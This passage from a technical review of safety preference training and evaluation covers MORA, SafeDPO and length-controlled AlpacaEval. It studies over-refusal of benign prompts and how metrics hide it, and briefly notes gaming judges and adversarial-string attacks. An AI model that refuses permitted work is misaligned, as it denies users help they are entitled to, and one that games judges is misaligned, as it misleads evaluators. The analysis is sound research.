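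4. Discard any version on which all eight responses are safe or all are unsafe. From the rest, keep the version with the largest gap between the highest-scoring safe response and the lowest-scoring unsafe one.
5. Use those two responses as the winner and the loser of a DPO pair.

In one published example, a user asks how to balance the equation for burning methane and then, "by the way", how to make a bomb. Before training with MORA, the model answers the chemistry question and starts to explain how to make the bomb. After training, it declines the second request and explains the first in detail. The winning response to a mixed prompt like this has to be both safe and useful, which a pure safety prompt rarely allows.

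MORA replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these rewritten examples. The next table compares MORA with other methods on a mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback. RSDPO-W samples several responses and trains on the pair with the largest reward gap. MO-ODPO writes the desired weights for helpfulness and harmlessness into the prompt and trains on newly generated responses.

| Training on both goals at once | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness win rate |
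|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Averaged weights of two DPO models | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA was best on both measures, and it beat the two methods that were nearly as safe by 9 to 10 points in helpfulness. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model first for helpfulness and then for safety, adding 0 to 5,000 rewritten examples to the second stage. As they added more examples, the win rate rose as high as 73% while the harmless ratio stayed above 97%.

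The table also weakens the claim about a ceiling. RSDPO-W and MO-ODPO reached win rates of about 70% with ordinary prompts, so the limit of about 54% in the first experiment was specific to its combination of data and training. Plain DPO on both goals at once produced a harmless ratio of 99.5% in one experiment and 56.2% in the other. The experiments used different helpfulness data and different sources for the responses, and those choices evidently mattered more than mixing the goals.

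MORA's rewritten prompts also add helpfulness training to what used to be pure safety data. A useful control would add the same number of harmless requests as separate prompts, to test whether the requests need to be combined in one message. The study used Llama Guard both to select safe responses for training and to evaluate the final models, which may favour MORA. It also didn't test for over-refusal, although a model trained to decline part of a message might start declining parts of harmless ones.

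### One goal after the other

Sequential training gave poor helpfulness in the first MORA experiment, but not in a later comparison that used UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data. There, plain DPO on safety and then helpfulness gave a harmless ratio of 56.5% and a win rate of 72.3%. The reverse order gave 75.1% and 62.4%. The model did better on whichever goal it was trained on last, but in either order it scored well above the SFT model on both measures.

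Bhandari and colleagues found that how much a model forgets of its earlier training depends on the data. They measured the share of held-out pairs on which training had increased the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, so 50% means no change from the starting model. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, helpfulness training lowered the earlier harmlessness score from 67.0% to 61.4%. In the reverse order, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness score from 66.1% to 55.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training.

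The gradients of the second goal were nearly perpendicular to those of the first, even where the earlier score fell. Bhandari and colleagues think the forgetting is more likely to come from gradual drift of the weights or differences in the strength of the two training signals than from updates that directly oppose each other. Their score is based on the probabilities of fixed responses, so a stable score does not guarantee that the model still refuses dangerous requests when it writes its own responses. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* examines the order of training in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

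### What open recipes disclose

Developers of open models publish their DPO settings more readily than the exact share of safety data. The OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI are among the best documented. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the setup for OLMo 2, a model from 2024. It uses β = 5.0, which looks fifty times as high as the usual 0.1, but the loss divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens:

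u = 5 · ( log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] / |y_w| − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] / |y_l| ).

This is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and β = 0.01 for responses of 500 tokens. Dividing by length matters for safety because refusals are often much shorter than harmful answers. If a refusal has 25 tokens and the harmful answer 500, a change in the refusal's log-probability counts 20 times as much as the same change in the harmful answer's. The refusal's probability then falls only if the overlap between the two gradients exceeds 20‖g_w‖², instead of ‖g_w‖² as in ordinary DPO. Length normalisation should therefore make likelihood displacement less likely on such pairs, although a longer answer may also have a larger gradient.

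OLMo 3, from late 2025, also uses β = 5.0. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same settings as the original 7-billion-parameter model, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), puts more emphasis on the preference pairs. Using better models to write the responses did not at first improve on the OLMo 2 data, but results improved when the developers made the winner and loser in each pair differ more clearly in quality. The best amount of preference data also varied by task.

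Li, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026) how they trained the video platform Bilibili's Index, a Chinese-English model with 1.9 billion parameters. They used β = 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass over more than 100,000 pairs. The pairs cover writing, instruction following and safety, but the description of the data does not give the number in each category.

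Li and colleagues compared two sources of refusals for the safety pairs. In the first version, people wrote the refusals, and the SFT model's normal answers served as the rejected responses. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate too far and made the model forget other abilities. These side effects disappeared in the second version, where a special instruction made the SFT model write the refusals itself. They explain that the human refusals were very improbable under the SFT model, so learning them required larger changes. The report gives no refusal rates for the two versions, but its account suggests that two mixtures with the same γ can differ in over-refusal only because their refusals came from different sources.

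## Measuring helpfulness: win rates and length control

Many of the helpfulness results so far are win rates, which depend not only on the model but also on the prompts, the opponent, the judge and how ties are handled. Answer length also affects them, which is a particular problem after safety training because refusals are short.

### From prompts to a percentage

AlpacaEval 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues used to test BFPO, is a typical example. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure:

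1. The model under test answers 805 fixed instructions.
2. An opponent answers the same instructions. The opponent is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023.
3. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The order of the answers is random, because judges can favour a position.
4. The average of these probabilities, times 100, is the win rate.

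Readers can learn little from a win rate unless they know which model was the opponent. Some studies still use text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and their win rates are not comparable with those against GPT-4 Turbo.

Win rates also depend on the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made language model judges popular by showing that strong ones agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But when Dubois and colleagues compared judges, Mistral Large scored 28% against GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judge, 33% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 46% when it judged itself. All three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order, so rankings may be more reliable than the percentages.

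Researchers also count ties in different ways. Suppose a model wins 45 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 30. Its win rate is 45% if only wins count, 57.5% if a tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties are excluded. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026) counts every tie as a success, which would give 70%.

Finally, a win rate has a sampling error. If p is the win rate as a fraction and n the number of prompts, the standard error is

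√( p(1 − p) / n ).

A 60% win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of √(0.24/805), or 1.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 56.6% to 63.4%. With the 129 helpfulness prompts of the SACPO study, the interval would run from about 51.5% to 68.5%.

The formula assumes that each comparison is either won or lost. Judges that give probabilities usually produce slightly smaller standard errors. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports standard errors of 1.25 to 1.47 points for win rates between 22% and 48%, where the formula gives 1.5 to 1.8. Neither set of errors accounts for differences between training runs or bias in the judge.

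### Longer answers win more often

Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, asking it to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its normal answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%, a difference of 41 points.

Judges' preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, so their judge was not rewarding length alone.

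People also favour longer answers. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. An answer one standard deviation longer was about 11 points more likely to win when users judged, 6 points when GPT-4o judged and 14 points when Llama 3 70B judged.

The preference for length inflates the measured benefit of DPO, because DPO tends to lengthen answers. Hu and colleagues compared Tulu 2 models from 2023 before and after DPO. They measured the gain in win rate both against the usual opponent and against GPT-4 answers about as long as the tested model's.

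| Model size | Average words, before → after DPO | Gain, usual opponent | Gain, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain remained once the lengths were similar, but between a sixth and a third of it disappeared.

### The first length penalty for DPO

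Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for dialogues, 38 against 35 for summaries). Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lowering β made the answers even longer.

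Park and colleagues traced this to responses outside the dataset. They treated β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the reward the model had learned. This reward was only weakly related to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on responses the model wrote itself.

Their remedy subtracts α points of reward for every token. Repeating the DPO derivation with r(x, y) − α|y|, where |y| is the length in tokens, gives

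L = −log σ( u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

With α = 0.01 and a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser, the added term is 0.5, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50 (leaving out the constant factor β). If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.62. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won.

The length penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. It also allowed a lower β without the usual growth in length. Penalised models with a low β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. In a longer run on the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, by which time its answers had almost doubled in length, whereas the penalised model kept improving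 for two passes. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later refined the idea and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

Park and colleagues did not examine refusals, but their length penalty would also strengthen the training towards refusal on mixed pairs where the refusal is the shorter response. Suppose a 25-token refusal is preferred to a 500-token harmful answer. With α = 0.01, the loss is −log σ(u − 4.75), which is SafeDPO's loss with a safety margin of 4.75.

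### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues leave training alone and correct the win rate afterwards. They ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the opponent's. To estimate this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. On prompt x, the log-odds of the tested model winning are

A + K · tanh(d/s) + B · q(x).

- A is the model's overall advantage over the opponent.
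- d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of d over the prompts. K is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off at ±1, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
- q(x) describes how difficult the prompt is for the opponent, and B how much this matters for the model under test.

They estimated q(x) once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and then estimated A, K and B separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore does not change older scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set d to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaged the predicted probabilities over the prompts. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the model with its opponent turns 60% into 40%.

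Suppose a model has a raw win rate of 60%, which is 0.405 on the log-odds scale. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's and K is 0.4, so length contributes 0.4 × tanh(1), or about 0.3. Removing this leaves 0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. If the answers had been one standard deviation shorter, the correction would have added 0.3 and raised the win rate to 67%. (The real calculation does this prompt by prompt, so the result can differ a little.)

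Corrections of this size changed the leaderboard of March 2024. The opponent's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The small Mistral model beat Claude 3 Opus on raw win rate but fell ten points behind it after the length correction. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The correction also reduced the effect of asking GPT-4 Turbo for short or detailed answers, narrowing the range of its win rates to 41.9%–51.6%.

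More recent studies have found the same divergence between the two rates. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most preference losses raised a small model's raw win rate, but many lowered its length-controlled win rate. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) found that one model's answers grew much longer in the last training rounds and that its length-controlled win rate fell.

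### What the correction assumes

The regression can separate length from quality only if a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the opponent's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If a model's answers are always longer, the data contains no cases of equal length, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

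Hu and colleagues tested the correction against human judgements, using GPT-4 with three prompts. The third prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. People compared the answers first with GPT-4's normal answers and then with GPT-4 answers of similar length.

| Answers | People, normal opponent | Judge, raw | People, similar length | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
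| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

It is fairer to compare the last column with the third than with the first, because the correction estimates the result at equal length, whereas the first column records people's judgements of answers of different lengths. Hu and colleagues use the first column, find gaps of up to 24 points and conclude, too harshly, that the correction is unreliable. Against the third column, the errors are 6, 2 and 10 points. The largest error affects the best answers. Their quality and length had increased together, so the correction removed some of the quality along with the length.

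Developers can also game the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved it between 23% and 29% by changing the length that a model was told to aim for. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reached 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. That attack exploited the judge, so correcting for length cannot prevent it.

Judges seem to be poor at assessing concision, so the alternative of telling them to prefer concise answers may not work well. Janiak and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's judgements with those of human annotators on 1,920 question–response pairs. The model and the annotators agreed 98.4% of the time on safety but only 63.2% on conciseness.

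### When the short answer is a refusal

The length correction treats length as a side effect that can be removed without changing an answer's content. This makes sense for a model that pads its answers, but not for one that refuses. A refusal is short because it leaves out what the user asked for, and a measure of helpfulness should detect that omission. The standard refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) averaged 17 words, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval average 363.

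Suppose a model wins half its comparisons and its answers are as long as the opponent's. After safety training, it refuses 10% of the prompts, all of them benign, and each refusal has a 5% chance of winning. Its other answers are unchanged. The raw win rate falls to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5%. The refusals are all much shorter than the opponent's answers, so in the regression tanh(d/s) is close to −1 for them and zero for the other answers. If we leave out prompt difficulty, the best fit is A = 0 and K = 2.9, which attributes the whole drop to length. Setting d to zero then gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%, the same as before safety training.

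The real correction should hide less than this, because Dubois and colleagues add a penalty that keeps K small. They introduced it to stop a very similar trick, in which they cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and still 12.2% with it. A model that refuses too often produces the same pattern even if nobody is trying to game the metric, since its worst answers are also its shortest.

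Using language models as judges can hide some of the loss of helpfulness, even before length control is applied. Pasch looked at 2,655 refusals that gave an ethical reason, such as possible harm.

| Who decides | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% |

With response length held constant, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points when users judged, but by only 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama did. GPT-4o was about as strict as users on refusals that gave a technical reason, such as a lack of current data, so its leniency seems to concern safety rather than brevity. Pasch suggests that the model judges learned this leniency from their own safety training. The study does not separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, so GPT-4o may sometimes have been right to prefer the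 refusal. The scores also depend heavily on how ties are counted. With users as judges, ethical refusals score 8% if only wins count and 49% if ties count as successes.

Refusals have measurable drawbacks outside these comparisons. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinated answers, although an explanation made infrequent refusals more acceptable. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used chat logs in which the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered nearly identical prompts. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, while the other six showed no clear effect. All the prompts had at least a slight moderation risk, so the figures include justified refusals.

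### Why a stable win rate can hide over-refusal

Even an unbiased judge can only penalise refusals that occur in the test. AlpacaEval's instructions come from five general collections, including 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 188 from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations. *Safety Game* (2025) describes the AlpacaEval prompts it used as everyday requests with no plausible safety concern.

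Suppose 8 of the 805 instructions, or 1%, sound dangerous but are harmless. If a model with a 50% win rate starts refusing all eight and loses each of those comparisons, its win rate falls by only half a percentage point. The 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side, so a researcher could not detect the change.

Helpfulness can fall sharply on prompts chosen to expose over-refusal. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5 7B's compliance with XSTest requests from 94.4% to 81.6%. A general instruction set with few prompts of this kind might not reveal the drop, so a separate test of over-refusal is necessary even when the win rate has not changed.

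### Few safety papers report both rates

Comparing raw and length-controlled win rates would at least show how much the length correction matters after safety training, but few safety papers report both. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), for example, measures general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that reveals little about how long or useful a model's ordinary answers are.

*STAIR* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, two chat models from 2024, with DPO on 25,000 safety examples and 25,000 general ones. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 25.6% to 15.3%, and Qwen2's fell from 20.1% to 11.5%. The main table has only one AlpacaEval column, so readers cannot tell whether the models refused more, wrote shorter answers or wrote worse ones. Safety training may not be the main cause of the drop, because the developers had already done preference training on both models and the general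 data may have been worse than what the developers used.

Raw and length-controlled win rates are easier to find together in work on general helpfulness. For Llama 3 8B, *AlphaPO* reports raw win rates of 36.8% for DPO and 36.9% for SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model. After length control, SimPO leads by 42.1% to 39.2% because its answers are shorter. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), the SFT model wrote the longest answers, and its win rate fell the most under length control, by 4.6 points. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is about refusals and reports both rates, but for models trained on the general UltraFeedback data. None of these figures shows how length control affects the win rate of a model that has become more cautious.

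Researchers could avoid the problem by counting refusals separately. If a model refuses a share ρ of the prompts, then

raw win rate = (1 − ρ) · win rate when answering + ρ · win rate when refusing.

In the earlier example, this gives 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5%, which shows that the loss comes from the refusals. Length control would then apply only to prompts that both the model and its opponent answered. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) already splits length differences this way for models that process images and text, into a change in the refusal rate and changes in the length of refusals and of answers. There, refusals accounted for at most 1.8% of the difference. After safety training, the share could be much larger. If answers average 300 words and refusals 17, raising the refusal rate from 2% to 12% shortens the average response by 28 words, even if the remaining answers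 stay the same length.

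## Measuring harmlessness and over-refusal, and how the scorer changes the ranking

Win rates on ordinary instructions miss both harmlessness and over-refusal. Researchers measure harmlessness by counting unsafe answers to harmful requests, and over-refusal by counting refusals of benign requests that resemble harmful ones. Another model usually decides which answers are unsafe and which are refusals, and the choice of this scorer can reverse the ranking of two training methods. The SafeDPO study is a useful case because Kim and colleagues scored the same trained models in several ways and published the results even where they disagree.

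### What counts as an unsafe answer

The attack success rate equals 100% minus the harmless ratio when both are measured on the same prompts with the same scorer. But scorers differ in what they count as a failure.

| Scorer | What it reads | What it counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Answer | Any answer without a stock refusal phrase |
| OpenAI Moderation | Answer | Text in a listed category such as violence |
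| Llama Guard 3 | Request and answer | Text it classifies as unsafe |
| HarmBench classifier | Request and answer | A clear instance of the behaviour requested |
| Cost model | Request and answer | A cost above zero |
| GPT-4 in the SafeDPO study | Request and answer | A safety score of five or less out of ten |

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tried to provoke harmful answers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the scorer.

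In one example from Wan and colleagues, Llama 3 was asked for a fake news story and wrote an absurd one about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and a GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. The model had done roughly what the user asked, but the result could hardly hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues therefore separate compliance with the instruction from harmful consequence, which scorers weigh differently.

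A low attack success rate also doesn't mean the answers are good, as Cherednichenko and Klypa found with DPO at β = 0.01.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

The standard test of over-refusal is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023), a set of 450 handwritten prompts. Of these, 250 are safe, with 25 in each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense ("How do I kill a Python process?"), and others ask about violence in a video game, a definition or a historical event. The other 200 are unsafe counterparts that differ only slightly from the safe prompts, such as by asking how to kill a person instead of a process. They are meant to catch models that comply with everything, but Röttger and colleagues warn that they are not a comprehensive safety test.

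They sort answers into three classes:

- Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even an inaccurate one.
- Full refusal includes answers that only offer an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it.
- Partial refusal mixes the two, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then listing ways to pass the time.

Partial refusals are hard to score automatically. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, human annotators found 38.0% full and 21.6% partial refusals on the safe prompts, while GPT-4 found 30.4% and 5.6%. Keyword matching cannot separate the two classes and put the total refusal rate at 48.4%. It also wrongly counted "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. All three methods ranked the five models tested in the same order, so the rankings were more reliable than the refusal rates.

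By 2024 the strongest models answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore built a much larger test automatically. Mixtral, a lightly moderated model, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five prompts that should be safe but might still trigger a refusal. Three other language models voted on whether each prompt was safe. The test has 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

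Some harmful prompts get through this filter. In a check against expert labels, the three models together passed 96% of the safe prompts and 16% of the harmful ones. If 10% of the candidates are harmful, the filter keeps 864 safe prompts and 16 harmful ones out of every 1,000 candidates, so 1.8% of the final set is mislabelled as safe. The error rate could be much higher in the hard subset of 1,000 prompts than in the full set of 80,000, unless later checks removed the errors. The hard subset consists of prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and strong models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful.

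In a user study, *ORFuzz* (2025) counts a response as over-refusal only if the request is benign and the model declined on safety grounds. By this definition, a response that the model has no access to today's share prices is not over-refusal.

### One set of models, three helpfulness scores

SafeDPO scored slightly higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, 4.61 against 4.23, under the reward model used in the main comparison. When Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with an earlier reward model from the same Peking University group, Safe RLHF scored far higher than SafeDPO, 10 against 1.35.

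The two pairs of numbers are on different scales. On the earlier scorer's scale, 0 and 10 are the lowest and highest results among the models compared. On the later scorer's scale, 0 is again the reference model's result and 10 is the result for DPO on helpfulness labels. The table also shows the earlier scores converted to the later scale, along with GPT-4's scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | Earlier scorer, as published | Earlier scorer, converted | Later scorer | GPT-4 |
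|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.19 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 4.85 | 10.0 | 10.00 | 4.32 |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 4.16 | 8.5 | 9.08 | 5.43 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 0.00 | −0.4 | 0.52 | 6.69 |
| Safe RLHF | 10.00 | 21.0 | 4.23 | 7.68 |
| SafeDPO | 1.35 | 2.5 | 4.61 | 8.14 |

The three DPO models score about the same with either reward model. SafeDPO gains two points with the later one, while Safe RLHF falls from 21.0 to 4.2. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to over-optimisation. Safe RLHF had trained against a reward model with nearly the same data, architecture and settings as the earlier scorer. The results fit this explanation well, since Safe RLHF is the only method that trained this way and its score changes by far the most.

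The later scorer is independent of Safe RLHF's training run but comes from the same research group, so it may still share some of the earlier scorer's biases.

Changing the scorer affected the harmlessness results less. The earlier cost model gave SafeDPO a harmless ratio of 96.0% and Safe RLHF 91.3%, the same ranking as under the later cost model. But Safe RLHF had the better average harmlessness score, 11.8 against 7.7. The two measures can disagree because a higher score for an already safe answer raises the average but not the harmless ratio, which is the share of answers that count as safe.

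### When a harmful answer counts as helpful

GPT-4 ranked the reference model last of eight for helpfulness, but human annotators ranked it first of the three models they saw. The five annotators, who had passed a screening test, labelled two answers per model for each of 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set.

| Training | Labelled safe | Labelled helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
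| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The disagreement comes from the definition of helpfulness. Annotators were told to judge helpfulness without considering morality or personal safety. Kim and colleagues give the example of a frustrated user who wants to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. One answer explains how, and the other suggests breaks, breathing exercises and talking to someone. Annotators were supposed to label the explanation helpful but harmful, and the advice harmless but unhelpful.

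The prompt used to score helpfulness with GPT-4 listed qualities such as accuracy, completeness and politeness. It did not mention safety, but GPT-4 still penalised harmful answers. For a question about the best scams for taking people's money, a detailed list of eight scams scored 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, while SafeDPO's answer, which advised against fraud and suggested a side job, scored 8.

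Across all eight models in the study, the rank correlation between GPT-4's helpfulness scores and its harmless ratios is 0.90, so its helpfulness score was close to a second safety score. The rank correlation between the later reward model's scores and the cost model's harmless ratios is −0.10. GPT-4's instructions for scoring harmlessness also included helpfulness. They called for answers that follow the user's instructions and, if already safe, try to be more helpful.

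On harmful prompts, the definition of helpfulness largely determines whether safety training shows a trade-off. If helpfulness means doing what the user asked, every refusal lowers the helpfulness score, so safety training must produce a trade-off. If a harmful answer cannot be helpful, the same training improves both scores without a trade-off. Both definitions are valid, and they mostly agree on benign prompts, so measuring helpfulness there avoids the problem.

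In the human labels, at most 43.0% of the reference model's answers were both safe and helpful, because only 43.0% were safe. For SafeDPO, 94.3% were safe and 49.9% were helpful, so at least 44.2% (94.3% + 49.9% − 100%) were both. Even by the annotators' strict definition, then, SafeDPO gave about as many answers that were both safe and helpful as the reference model, and possibly more. With 200 answers per model, the difference in safety between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is too small to be meaningful.

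### Comparing only the safe answers

To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as judge and compared SafeDPO with each baseline only on prompts where both answers were safe.

| Baseline | SafeDPO preferred, all pairs | SafeDPO preferred, both answers safe |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 84.5% | 62.1% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 83.4% | 82.3% |
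| Safe RLHF | 65.9% | 59.7% |
| SACPO | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| P-SACPO | 70.8% | 68.2% |

The restriction lowered SafeDPO's win rate against DPO trained on helpfulness labels by 22 points, which means much of its apparent lead in helpfulness came from the DPO model's unsafe answers. SafeDPO still won every comparison, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence of a real improvement in helpfulness.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the choice of prompts depends on how the models answered. When Kim and colleagues classified answers with the cost model, SafeDPO and DPO trained on helpfulness labels both answered safely on only 300 of the 798 prompts, while SafeDPO and Safe RLHF both did so on 701. Each row of the table therefore uses a different set of prompts, and the win rates in the last column are not comparable across rows.

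The comparison excludes the prompts that matter most for the trade-off. If a baseline follows a dangerous instruction and SafeDPO declines, the pair is dropped, so any helpfulness SafeDPO gave up by declining isn't counted. An unsafe baseline is judged only on the minority of prompts where it happened to be careful, and these may not be the prompts it handles best. GPT-5.1 may also score the more cautious of two safe answers higher. The comparison does show that SafeDPO's safe answers were not just bare refusals that any other safe answer would beat. A random sample of benign prompts, the same for all methods, would give better evidence about helpfulness.

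### SafeDPO on XSTest

XSTest comes closer to that. Kim and colleagues again used GPT-5.1 as judge and counted full and partial refusals together.

| Training | Over-refusal, 250 safe prompts | Harmless, 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
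| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100.0% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the safe prompts, Safe RLHF eight, SACPO six and P-SACPO three. The gap between SafeDPO and SACPO is far too large to be chance, but the last three methods are too close to rank reliably. SafeDPO's perfect score on 200 prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, and the score covers only short, direct requests with no attempted attack.

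GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the eight models, but in this test SafeDPO refused more benign prompts than any of the other six models tested. GPT-4's helpfulness scores were based on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K questions, which are mostly dangerous, so the scores can reward careful refusals but cover few cases where a refusal would be unnecessary.

### How often safety scorers are wrong

Wan and colleagues applied eight scorers to the same answers to see how much the scorer matters by itself. They attacked two old models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 harmful requests each, adding an optimised string of characters to every request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 successful attacks.

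| Scorer | Successes missed | Answers wrongly added | Llama 2 attack success | Llama 3 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |

By the human labels, the two models were about equally safe. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more dangerous because it scores only the answer and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Keyword matching and Llama Guard 3 missed few successes (seven and three, respectively) but wrongly counted 27 and 20 other answers as successes.

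The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a GPT-4o judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did. One person's labels are not ground truth, but they do show that a published rate may depend heavily on such choices.

Errors don't always change a ranking. Let p be the true share of unsafe answers, h the share of unsafe answers that the scorer catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

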